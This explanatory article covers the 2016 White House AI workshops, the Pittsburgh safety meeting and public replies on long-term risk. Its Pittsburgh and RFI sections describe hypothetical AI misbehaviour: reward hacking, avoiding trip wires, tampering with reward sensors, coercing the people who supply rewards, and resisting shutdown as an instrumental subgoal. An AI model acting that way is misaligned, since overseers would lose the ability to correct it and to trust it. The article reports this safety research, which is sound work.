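# The 2016 White House workshops on artificial intelligence

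## What were the workshops, and what did Seattle, Washington and New York discuss?

Between May and July 2016, the White House held a series of public workshops on artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build computer systems that do things people usually think require intelligence. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, ran the series with universities and professional associations. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) used the results in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, its report of 12 October 2016 ("the October report"). The NSTC coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and OSTP's director manages it.

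AI had been improving quickly since about 2010, as large stores of data, better learning algorithms and faster computers reinforced one another. In one well-known image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. Technology companies were investing more and more in the field. Meanwhile, FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted recent public commentary about an "apocalyptic threat" from learning machines.

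Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, announced the workshops on 3 May in a blog post, reprinted by Robohub as *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). Felten expected benefits in healthcare, education and transport, and warned that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways". The post also announced a new NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which was to track technical milestones at home and abroad and to increase the use of AI in government services before the administration ended. Twenty departments and agencies joined it, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration.

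Three terms recur in the debate. Narrow AI, the only kind that existed in 2016, means systems for one kind of task, such as translation or image recognition. General AI (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) means a future system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in general. The workshops in Seattle, Washington and New York dealt mostly with Narrow AI, while a separate workshop in Pittsburgh covered safety and control.

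### The calendar

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
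| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council; New York University |

The NSTC counted more than 2,000 in-person attendees across the workshops, and over 3,500 people watched the Washington livestream alone. Government staff also attended separate meetings that the co-hosts arranged around each workshop.

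Accounts differ on how many workshops there were. Felten announced four in his post of 3 May, and the next day Inside Privacy (2016), a law blog, listed the dates for Seattle, Washington, Pittsburgh and New York. The October report lists five because it includes the Stanford event, a session at that year's Global Entrepreneurship Summit. Journalists continued to count four until the series ended.

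### Seattle: who answers for a machine's decision?

In *White House brings first AI workshop to UW*, Boyle (2016) described an auditorium at the University of Washington's law school that was full all afternoon. The University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016) listed about as many lawyers as computer scientists among the speakers. The speakers included Ryan Calo, a law professor at the university and one of the organisers; Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation in Seattle; Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher; Jack Balkin of Yale Law School; and Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research.

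Nobody from the government came to propose a law. MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016) quoted Felten as saying, "We are nowhere near the point of broadly regulating AI." Calo wanted the government to use its other tools, such as coordination between agencies and its power as a buyer. Etzioni, who gave the keynote, thought it was far too early for regulation. He argued that machine learning was still in its Dark Ages and worked well only on tidy problems like board games and highway driving. He had made a similar point in San Francisco the day before. According to Fortune (2016), he said that human language was far harder for a computer than Go, the complex board game at which the program AlphaGo had recently beaten a human champion.

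Etzioni argued that the people who build and use an AI system are accountable for what it does. "My robot did it" could be no excuse, he said, because deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent advances, was by his estimate "still 99 percent human work".

That settles whom to blame, but it does much less to help the person affected. Calo had given an example in KNKX's *White House, University of Washington Co-Host Artificial Intelligence Workshop* (2016), a radio report from the day before. If you are on the no-fly list, there is no dossier you could read and correct, because a program has searched a mass of information and calculated a likelihood that you are a problem. "How do you appeal that?" Calo asked. Somebody in government is responsible for the list, but that doesn't give you any evidence to dispute.

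One speaker took the idea further by comparing AI with an administrative agency. (The NSTC's summary doesn't name the speaker and covers Seattle, Washington and New York together, so the argument may not have come up first in Seattle.) Legislatures hand decisions to agencies because agencies have expertise that legislatures lack. But the delegation comes with conditions: due process for the people affected, openness and outside oversight, and limits on what the agency may decide. Some speakers wanted an equivalent theory for handing decisions to machines, which would include some form of explanation for each decision.

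AI experts at the same workshops doubted that explanations would be easy to supply. According to the October report, when a human official's reasoning is opaque, it is usually because the official cannot put into words why a decision felt right. A trained model's decision procedure is known with mathematical precision, but it may consist of hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, which is too much to interpret. This weakens the comparison with agencies, because a court can order an agency to give reasons, but if it ordered the same of a model, it could get the complete procedure and still not understand the decision.

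On 23 May, the day before the Seattle workshop, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an article on a commercial tool that scores defendants on their risk of committing further crimes. Some American judges were using such scores in sentencing and bail hearings, and ProPublica presented evidence that the scores were racially biased. A Seattle panel discussed the case the next day, and the NSTC later called risk-prediction tools of this kind a commonly cited example across the workshops. Balkin's view was close to Etzioni's. He saw the problem as people "using technological tools to oppress other humans". The October report goes somewhat further and warns against assuming that an algorithm is biased only if its developers are. A model that learns from skewed records can reproduce the skew even if nobody intends it to.

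Several academics in Seattle favoured a remedy they called the "information fiduciary". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to act in good faith for someone else, and the proposal would put a similar duty on those who collect large amounts of data and apply AI to it. A developer who trained a system on poor data, or built old prejudices into it, could then be liable. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who specialises in self-driving cars, wanted companies to make a public case for the safety of their vehicles and then monitor them for as long as they were in use. He opposed fixed design rules at that stage because they might get in the way of a safer machine, according to Stanford CIS's *The White House Is Finally Prepping for an AI-Powered Future*, an extract from a report in Wired magazine.

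General AI came up mainly as an issue to postpone. Etzioni said there was ample time to deal with it and that jobs and privacy should come first, according to *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. When an audience member pressed him, he conceded that as software grows more complex "we will see more unexpected behavior". Domingos added that learning systems often fail in ways people do not, so their behaviour outside the laboratory is hard to predict. Both remarks apply to general AI as well as to narrow systems.

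### Washington: what the technology could already do

The second workshop was much more cheerful. Its sessions covered urban computing, the environment, health and public welfare. The keynote speakers were Eric Horvitz, a director at Microsoft Research, and Lynn Overmann, an OSTP adviser who spoke on criminal justice (Wright and Hager, 2016, *White House OSTP Report*).

The best figures came from work on traffic lights. Most signals in American cities run on fixed timings that engineers set for average conditions at one moment, and these go out of date. Stephen Smith's group at Carnegie Mellon University had built Surtrac, which senses approaching vehicles and divides green time between the approaches as traffic changes. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Hager, Drobnis and colleagues, 2017), the workshop's official report, reports that in a first deployment in the East End of Pittsburgh,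 travel times fell by 25 percent, waiting times by over 40 percent and emissions by 21 percent. These are the developers' own figures for one part of one city, but Pittsburgh had found them good enough to extend the network to 50 intersections and fund another 150. Conn reported that Smith also admitted that an early version had mistakenly ignored pedestrians.

Milind Tambe, who had used game theory to schedule security at airports and ports, was applying the same methods to elephant poaching. In his project, PAWS, a learning program studies records of past poaching and predicts where poachers are likely to strike. A second program uses that prediction to plan wardens' patrols that deter as much poaching as possible at the lowest cost. PAWS bases its model of poachers on what they have actually done, rather than assuming they are perfectly rational, as textbook game theory would. The case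 study in the official report explains the method but gives no count of snares found or animals saved, so it is weaker evidence than the traffic figures.

In a third project, the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy, working with a White House initiative on police data, had built a system that gives each police officer a risk score. The score is based on the officer's demographics, training and pay, as well as complaints and dispatch records. Hager and colleagues report that, compared with the existing warning system, the new one correctly identified 10 to 20 percent more of the officers who went on to have an "adverse incident" with the public within a year, and cut false alarms by 50 to 60 percent.

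Much like the tool in the ProPublica article, this program learns from past records which people are likely to cause harm, and ranks them. That approach had been treated as a scandal in Seattle but was presented as a success in Washington. The uses differ, since a high score was meant to get an officer preventive help, whereas a defendant's score could affect bail or a sentence. But both tools depend on who complained about whom and who wrote it down, and speakers in Washington knew this. Overmann and Roy Austin, another White House official, described problems with unintentionally biased programs in criminal justice.

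Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who presented work on bird migration, explained the problem to Conn. Volunteer birdwatchers go where they expect to find birds, and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so both sets of data reflect the observers' expectations as well as the facts. Dietterich said that researchers can often model this bias and correct for it if the data vary enough, but that nothing can be done if they don't. For example, if police never patrol a street, no algorithm can work out how much crime they would have found there.

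### New York: the next five to ten years

The organisers limited the last workshop to the following five to ten years, naming it "AI Now" and including "in the Near-Term" in its subtitle. Kate Crawford chaired it with Meredith Whittaker, the founder of Google's Open Research group. Microsoft Research and Google's group also supported the event, so two of the companies with the most at stake were involved in a meeting about who should control the technology.

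According to the AI Now Institute, about 100 experts met privately for a day and then joined an evening programme that was free and open to the public. The themes were inequality, labour, healthcare and ethics. In early May Robohub had also listed financial markets, which the organisers later dropped. Crawford saw power as the common thread. NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) quotes her asking who would benefit most, "who gets to decide how these systems work", and who would face the risks.

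"I want the people we elect controlling those norms, not the technology itself," said Latanya Sweeney, who directed the Data Privacy Lab at Harvard, according to GeekWire's report of the day. She had earlier found that Google's advertising system offered to look up arrest records when someone searched for a name that sounded black. She said she had suggested a change to the company, and "they chose not to do so". Sweeney also suggested that some AI systems might need safety tests and consumer reviews like those for physical products.

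The panelists disagreed about healthcare. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to analyse a million eye scans for early signs of disease, overseen by an independent review panel and subject to stricter privacy rules than America's. Lucy Suchman of Lancaster University, who studies how people and machines interact, doubted that a robot could care for the elderly at all and said she would rather pay human carers more.

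### Jason Furman's case for more AI

In New York, Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, said his biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of [it]". He said the previous decade had brought real innovation in robotics and AI, but the pace would have to be much faster "to really move the dial on productivity growth".

Furman argued that if machines were about to replace most workers, output per hour of human work should have been rising fast while employment fell. Instead, the United States was adding jobs, and productivity was growing disappointingly slowly. Nextgov's *How to Protect Workers From Job-Stealing Robots* (2016), which set out his case that September, put the number of new private-sector jobs since early 2010 at 15 million. On this view, more automation was a way out of stagnation. To indicate the possible gain, the NSTC cited a study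 of 17 countries that attributed about 0.4 percentage points of annual growth between 1993 and 2007 to robots, a little over a tenth of the total. Furman's council also calculated that doubling or even tripling the country's spending on research of all kinds would pay for itself in growth.

Furman relied on history in his argument about jobs. Hardly any occupations from the 1700s survive, yet over time about 95 percent of people who want work have found it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016). New technology changes which workers employers want but doesn't end the demand for workers. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the same side in the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), arguing that commentators overrate robots' ability to replace people and forget how often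 machines make people more productive.

Furman then raised the main objection himself, which was that pay can fall even at full employment. If a shop can install a self-service kiosk, its cashiers may keep their jobs only because they are "willing to do them for lower wages". His council expected low-wage jobs to be hit hardest and saw a risk that the gap between more and less educated workers would widen. AI could also temporarily lower the share of people in work, as earlier innovations had done, while those who lost jobs looked for others. Furman wanted more education, job training and help with finding work. He rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every adult, because he thought it meant giving up on people's ability to adjust.

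The figures on jobs and productivity are good evidence that AI had not displaced many workers by 2016, but they cannot show what much better AI would do. The historical argument is weaker for General AI, because displaced workers in the past moved to tasks that machines could not perform, and General AI, by definition, would leave no cognitive tasks of that kind. However, Furman was speaking to a workshop about the next five to ten years, and the precedent is a fair one for Narrow AI.

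Other speakers in New York raised a different concern about inequality, which training programmes would not address. Alicia Glen, a deputy mayor of New York City, warned that AI could discriminate whether or not anyone intended it to. Crawford asked who decides how the systems work, a question that can't be answered in terms of wages.

The White House returned to the subject on 20 December, when the Executive Office of the President released *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The report called for aggressive policy action to help workers whom automation would hurt and to ensure that everyone shared in the gains. Furman, one of its signatories, again said the biggest economic concern was too little AI.

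### The AI Now report and institute

The New York organisers published their own 25-page report, the AI Now report, in September 2016. It dealt mainly with power and accountability. On labour, it recommended research into how AI changes the relationship between workers and employers, as well as the number of jobs. Its example was software that in effect manages people. If the law treats the firm behind such software as a technology supplier rather than an employer, the workers may lose their legal protections.

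The report also addressed the problem Calo had raised before the Seattle workshop. People often did not know that a machine had made a decision about them, and those who did had no standard way to contest it. The report called for research and prototypes that would protect basic rights in such cases. Outside researchers trying to find errors faced a legal obstacle, because two American statutes, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, could outlaw "unauthorized" interactions with computer systems, even publicly accessible ones. The report recommended clarifying or amending both to permit testing for bias. This was probably its most practical proposal, since Congress could act on it without anyone first working out how to explain machine decisions.

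Other recommendations concerned who gets to build AI. Only a handful of large organisations could afford the data and computing power needed to train a system, so the report urged investment in shared infrastructure and wider access to data. It also recommended giving people affected by a system a say in its design, and bringing more women, minorities and people from outside computer science into the field. Only 13.7 percent of attendees at a leading machine-learning conference in 2015 were women, a figure the NSTC also used a month after the report.

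The New York workshop grew into an organisation. Crawford and Whittaker held a second symposium at the MIT Media Lab in 2017, under the name of the AI Now Initiative, and *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017) announced that the AI Now Institute would open at New York University that November. The institute kept labour as a subject, alongside bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and safety and critical infrastructure. The last of these had not been a theme of the New York workshop.

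## What was said in Pittsburgh about safety, control and superintelligence?

The Pittsburgh workshop was about safety and control. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organisers wrote that many technical leaders saw doubts about safety as the main limit on the use of AI. Some experts thought the ability to assure safety mattered more to the field's future than better algorithms. Spice's *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016) reported that William Scherlis, who organised the workshop, wanted to build safety into AI engineering while its practices were still forming.

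### Two meetings at Carnegie Mellon

The two-day event began on Monday 27 June with the university's own technical meeting, and the public workshop with OSTP followed on Tuesday 28 June. According to an invitation posted by CPS-VO (2016), an online network for researchers, the first day's discussions would inform the second.

The distinction matters in assessing how the White House workshops dealt with long-term risk, the danger that General AI or superintelligence escapes human control or pursues goals people did not intend. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists the speakers for both days. Monday's speakers included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had also spoken in Washington; Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science; Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute; and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google Brain. None of them is among the 17 speakers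 listed for Tuesday's panels. The October report places Moore and Amodei at "the workshop" and doesn't mention a separate technical day. Much of the recorded talk about superintelligence therefore comes from the preparatory meeting, although Felten spoke on both days, so OSTP was represented for at least part of that meeting.

The fullest written account is *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, which an attendee posted on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in superintelligence. The attendee shared that interest and focused on the points related to it, and warned that this makes superintelligence look like a more frequent topic than it was.

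The notes and the university's list give the first day's speakers in the same order. Other sources also support some of the notes' content. The NSTC recorded Moore's views on testing, and Amodei repeated his position that August in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. But the remarks on superintelligence by Horvitz and Mallah, and the descriptions of the audience's reactions, depend on the attendee's account.

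### Why learning systems are hard to test

Tom Mitchell, a Carnegie Mellon researcher, said on the Monday that standard pre-release testing doesn't work for learning systems. Engineers ordinarily release the same product they tested, but a system that keeps learning changes its behaviour, so earlier test results may no longer apply. It is even harder to predict what happens when several such systems, built by different companies, interact and adapt to one another.

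Even a system that has stopped learning can behave in too many ways for anyone to check them all. Moore called this a combinatorial explosion. The organisers' example was a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. A tester can easily arrange any one of these conditions, but each added condition multiplies the number of combinations.

According to the NSTC, Moore's practical answer was to test extensively. Because the workings of AI algorithms are so opaque, developers should make a long list of bad outcomes and write specialised tests to rule them out. As an example of inadequate testing, the NSTC described a program that captioned photographs and labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Its developers had found in tests that it was highly accurate across all photos, but that average hid a rare and grossly offensive error. Tests aimed at faces, with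 people reviewing the captions, could have caught it. However, developers can only write such tests for dangers they have thought of.

That limit matters most when a system leaves the "closed world" of the laboratory for the "open world", where it encounters situations its designers did not anticipate. Amodei told Conn in an interview that he had seen this problem in speech recognition. Programs trained on clear recordings of unaccented American speakers did very well on similar recordings and terribly on accented or noisy ones.

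Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, who had described the birdwatcher problem in Washington, distinguished between errors that a model allows for and events that it doesn't represent at all. For example, a self-driving car's program might be somewhat wrong when it puts the chance of a pedestrian stepping into the road at 1 percent, but it can't put any figure on an event it has no way of describing. Horvitz suggested running several models together and investigating a problem that shows up in any of them. Dietterich also wanted to widen what each model covers and search creatively for flaws, but he acknowledged that such a search can't prove a system safe.

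Dietterich also proposed "knowledge-level redundancy", which means giving a system several independent descriptions of the same thing. It might identify an object both by who owns it and by what it is for, and treat the result as certain only if the two agree. This would require wider experience and more data. Extra models and descriptions help only if they fail in different ways, since models trained on the same photographs could all miss the same thing.

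Jason Matheny directed IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. He told the public workshop that intelligence work depends on "corner cases", which are improbable but have high stakes, and that these cases have the fewest past examples to learn from.

Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody thought to test. Moore contrasted it with stochastic testing, in which engineers try a system on many randomly chosen cases, and said that attempts at proof often expose unsafe cases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) praised researchers who had formally verified the federal aircraft collision-avoidance system, but noted that this is often not feasible for modern machine learning. Sarah Loos of Google said that proving an AI system safe can take a very large amount of computing because the system has so many possible behaviours. A proof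 also starts from a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, so it does not cover anything the description leaves out.

Many speakers wanted AI researchers to learn from safety engineering, the established practice of showing that systems such as aircraft and power plants are acceptably safe. Safety engineers first do a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. They then assemble a "safety case", the argument and evidence that the remaining risk is tolerable. The NSTC later recommended that AI and safety professionals work together to build a field of AI safety engineering.

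"Acceptably safe" also requires someone to decide what is acceptable. Moore imagined a self-driving car that could hit a deer to give its driver a slightly better chance of survival. The programmers would have to specify how many deer a person is worth. He compared this to civil engineering, where designers have to assume how much they would spend to save a life.

Participants cited cybersecurity as a warning. Organisations had tried for decades to secure their systems and still suffered constant break-ins, and one participant said that a third of attacks exploited the security systems themselves. John Launchbury of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, recalled that secure designs for the internet had once existed, but the open, flexible design took off instead.

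### The cleaning robot and its five problems

Several speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out that month. Amodei wrote it with five researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and his talk was mostly a summary of it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which its designers set with a formula called the objective function.

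The first two problems arise when the designers choose the wrong formula. Suppose the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase is in the way. It will probably knock the vase over, because the formula gives the vase no value. This is a negative side effect. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they couldn't list everything else the robot might damage.

A more general remedy is to penalise change. The designers might subtract from the reward a measure of the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its starting state, *s*₀. But the robot would then try to prevent all change, including changes that people make. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. "Doing nothing" is hard to define, though, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do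 harm.

The second problem is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If the designers notice that clean offices use more bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. In one of the paper's real cases, researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would keep time, and got a radio that picked up the signal of a nearby computer. A cap on the total reward would discourage extreme schemes but would not stop the robot from closing its eyes. Designers could also plant a deliberate weakness as a trip wire and shut the system down if it exploited the weakness. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" warns that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trip wire and avoid it.

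Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when its designer can recognise good work but can't practically check it often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. It could get every case right by asking, but people wouldn't want a robot that asks a question every two minutes. Amodei and colleagues proposed training systems that receive their true reward only some of the time and must learn to use signs that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. They suggested first testing this on a simple balancing task, revealing the reward in a random 10 percent of trials to see whether the system still learned almost as fast.

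The last two problems come from learning itself. One of them, which the paper calls safe exploration, is that a robot has to try new things to improve, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Programmers of robot helicopters dealt with this by making the machine climb whenever it came too close to the ground. That works when there are few ways to fail and the designers know all of them, which would not be true of a system running a power grid.

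Robustness to distributional shift concerns a robot that learned its job in one place and works in another. It might use harsh factory chemicals in an office, or meet a pet for the first time and wash it with soap. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called for such a system to perform well in new conditions and to detect when it was performing badly. Amodei's speech programs did neither, and were often highly confident in their wrong transcriptions.

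"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a research agenda and contains no new experimental results. It describes its ideas on side effects and reward hacking as preliminary, and says that fully solving reward hacking looks very difficult. But it turned a vague worry into problems that researchers could start work on. Amodei said that this won over even Oren Etzioni, who had argued in Seattle that General AI could wait. Etzioni told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions".

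### The elephant in the room

Horvitz raised superintelligence in the first talk of the technical day. He called it "the elephant in the room" and said it was the reason some people had come. The audience was amused. According to the attendee's notes, Horvitz said scientists would have to engage with the public's concerns and with the experts who shared them, but did not say whether he found those concerns reasonable.

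Mallah made the most direct case for concern. He argued that a slight mismatch between a system's values and human values, on just one parameter, could lead to a very bad outcome, because the parameters of a machine-learning model don't correspond neatly to what people care about. He also raised instrumental subgoals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, that help with almost any final goal. A system might therefore adopt them without being asked.

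Mallah added that a system exploring an open world will eventually discover itself, which could lead to reward hacking or a loss of control. *Concrete Problems* notes that a reward is always computed somewhere physical, such as in a sensor or a chip, and a system that learns where this happens could tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the system has an incentive to coerce that person.

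Mallah got no questions in the panel that followed. The attendee sensed that some listeners had dismissed him as one of the superintelligence people, but admitted not knowing what most of the audience thought.

Amodei discussed some of the same dangers but drew a different conclusion. He regarded the long-term scenarios as extreme versions of accident risk and thought it was too early to work on them directly. In Conn's interview he said that reward hacking or side effects in a system more powerful than humans would produce the kind of scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described in his warnings about superintelligence. He called his disagreement with people like Bostrom tactical. Researchers make progress by testing an idea on a real system, seeing what fails and trying again, which they could not do with superintelligence in 2016.

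This argument depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Some plausibly do, since a better method for recognising unfamiliar situations should be useful at any level of ability. The trip wire is a harder case because it might pass every test on systems too simple to notice it, then fail on one that can. Success in early experiments would therefore be weak evidence that it protects against the danger that worried Bostrom.

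Other speakers were less worried about superintelligence. "Before we talk about Skynet we should focus on problems that we already have," said Claire Le Goues of Carnegie Mellon, referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In her talk, she compared AI safety with the familiar work of finding bugs in software. Mitchell thought humanity faced bigger risks in 2016 and hoped AI would help with them. Felten thought neither a "robot apocalypse" nor mass unemployment was likely.

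At the public workshop, the attendee recorded only one exchange that came close to the subject. Someone asked Launchbury whether countries racing to develop AI should go "slow and secure" or "fast and risky". The audience laughed, and Launchbury said "fast and secure".

Yet much of the ordinary technical discussion dealt with value alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people actually want), a central part of long-term risk. After Horvitz's talk, participants discussed how the trade-offs people say they want often lead to results they dislike. Speakers repeatedly discussed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. Conn, who by her count watched all four workshops, noticed that researchers at all of them insisted long-term concerns could wait, then described work on control and transparency that more advanced systems would also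 need.

The attendee was surprised that almost nobody took long-term safety seriously, and concluded that they did not seem to know the research on it. That conclusion is weak because the attendee had talked with about a dozen people from outside the organisations that study such risks, and later acknowledged not having asked any of them about it directly. The attendee was also guessing that most of them had come across the idea only through bad newspaper articles quoting Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking.

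### The fear of a public backlash

Moore had a further reason for wanting safe systems soon. He said AI could save many lives in the near future, but people might focus on one accident and overlook hundreds of lives saved invisibly. Their fear could then freeze research and cause another "AI winter", the field's term for its past collapses in funding. He spoke of a period of 12 to 24 months. Since one careless developer could cause this for everyone, he thought researchers shared the responsibility for preventing it.

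At the public workshop, Andrew Grotto, senior director for cybersecurity at the National Security Council, cited genetically modified crops as a precedent. He said Europe failed to adopt them widely in the 1990s because the public turned against them. People ignored the economic and health benefits, he said, and a few health incidents destroyed their trust in governments and producers. Grotto concluded that developers should never assume the public will see the benefits of a new technology.

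In the discussion afterwards, participants added to his example that European farmers had also feared for their livelihoods. They thought workers facing automation might react to AI in the same way. If so, preventing accidents would remove only part of the opposition. Amodei and colleagues also worried about public trust but were less inclined to blame the public. They wrote that small accidents could cause a "justified loss of trust" in automated systems.

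The attendee replied that Moore and Grotto's strategy made perfect sense if, and only if, worries about long-term safety were completely unfounded. In that case, public fear of AI does only harm, and calming it protects a valuable technology. But if the worries are sound, some of that fear is warranted, and a campaign to calm it could suppress a useful warning.

"Only if" goes too far as a verdict on the whole strategy, because preventing accidents is worthwhile either way. The objection is stronger against treating public concern mainly as a threat to funding. The attendee also advised people worried about the long term to oppose inaccurate news stories and make clear that they did not want to cut research budgets, arguing that cuts would do little to change how soon advanced AI arrived and would turn other researchers against them.

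When a panel discussed what the government should do, nobody was willing to say that it should regulate AI designs. The panellists preferred that officials guide and work with developers and set certification standards. Amodei now heads Anthropic, a leading AI company. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" of 30 November 2026, he called for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems could build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

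## What did the public tell the White House about long-term risk?

On 27 June 2016, the day the technical meeting opened in Pittsburgh, OSTP published a request for information (RFI), a notice inviting written comment from the public. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave people until 22 July to reply by web form, fax or post. They could answer any number of the questions, but OSTP would not consider responses longer than 2,000 words.

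The notice listed eleven topics, and the third was "the safety and control issues for AI". The first, second and fourth were law and governance, AI for public good, and social and economic effects, which matched the subjects of the other workshops. Six more covered research and training: the most pressing research questions, the most important gaps, scientific education, research across disciplines, useful data sets, and prizes or other incentives for new applications. The eleventh was anything else OSTP should consider. No topic mentioned General AI or superintelligence, so people who wrote about them did so on their own initiative.

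### Who replied

OSTP received 161 responses and published them on 6 September, according to the NSTC. Felten and Lyons (2016), who announced the release, thanked individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies for their expertise. The full file, OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), contains both papers close to the word limit and one-line jokes. One man welcomed his new artificial overlords, and another thought OSTP should put its questions to the AI. A third reply read, in full, "Use Clarke's three laws!", probably a reference to the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Someone signing as "Concerned Truck Driver" warned that AI research would automate one of the country's most common jobs.

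Some people also replied more than once. Respondents 5, 6 and 7 are one person, who sent a separate reply for each topic. Respondents 12 and 13 are one student, who sent the same paragraph twice. X, the Alphabet company formerly called Google X, sent nearly identical papers as 104 and 106, and the founder of a legal-software firm appears as both 86 and 88. Counting each of these once leaves at most 156 respondents. Two organisations concerned about long-term risk also each had two staff members write in. The responses therefore don't show how many Americans or researchers held a given view. They are useful for their arguments, which several respondents made more fully in writing than anyone had in Pittsburgh.

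### Getting exactly what you ask for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep very capable AI systems under control. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote MIRI's main submission. He worried that advanced systems "may pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals are not quite what people meant. He set aside the Hollywood story in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels.

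Soares compared this with writing a tax code. Legislators reward certain behaviour, hoping that people who chase the reward will also do good, and they often get it wrong. But taxpayers have some goodwill and common sense, which limits the damage. An AI system built simply to maximise a formula would have neither, and it would act at computer speed.

He supported this with a passage by Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading AI textbook. Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them and *k* is smaller than *n*, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

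An invented example shows why. Suppose a program divides 100 units of water a day among farms (*f*), a city (*c*) and a river (*r*), so that *f* + *c* + *r* = 100. Its designers care about all three but tell it to maximise only √*f* + √*c*. (The square roots mean that each extra unit of water adds a little less to the score than the one before.) Here *n* is 3 and *k* is 2. If the program leaves 20 units in the river and gives the farms and the city 40 each, it scores about 12.6. If it leaves nothing in the river and gives them 50 each, it scores about 14.1, the highest score possible, so it drains the river. The formula doesn't penalise leaving water in the river, but it gives points only for water sent to the farms or the city.

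A more capable program makes this worse. With the same formula, a weak program that could move only two of the river's 20 units would leave 18, while a better one would empty the river. Russell's "often" matters too, because a program has no reason to change something that doesn't compete with its goal, such as the colour of the pumps.

The obvious fix is to add √*r* to the formula, which gives each use a third of the water. But designers can add only what they remember. Anthony Aguirre made this point in a response for the Future of Life Institute, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection of the submissions. He wrote that people share so much unspoken knowledge about what matters that they leave much of it out when they write their values down. Even with great effort, they "cannot reliably think of what they've forgotten to think about". His colleague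 Richard Mallah, who had spoken in Pittsburgh, wrote in a separate submission that extra rules would only delay the trouble, since the system would look for the next easiest path to its goal.

Russell's second point was close to Mallah's in Pittsburgh about instrumental subgoals, such as staying switched on. Russell's is more speculative than his first. The water program can empty a river without any idea that it exists, but to protect itself, a system would have to understand that people might switch it off.

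### What research did they want?

Soares divided the useful research into three kinds. Value specification means writing objectives that capture what people intend, for example by having a system learn a person's goals by observing them. High reliability means making sure that a system actually pursues the objective it has. Error tolerance means limiting the harm when the designers have made a mistake. One error-tolerance problem is to design an objective that lets people shut a system down without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown.

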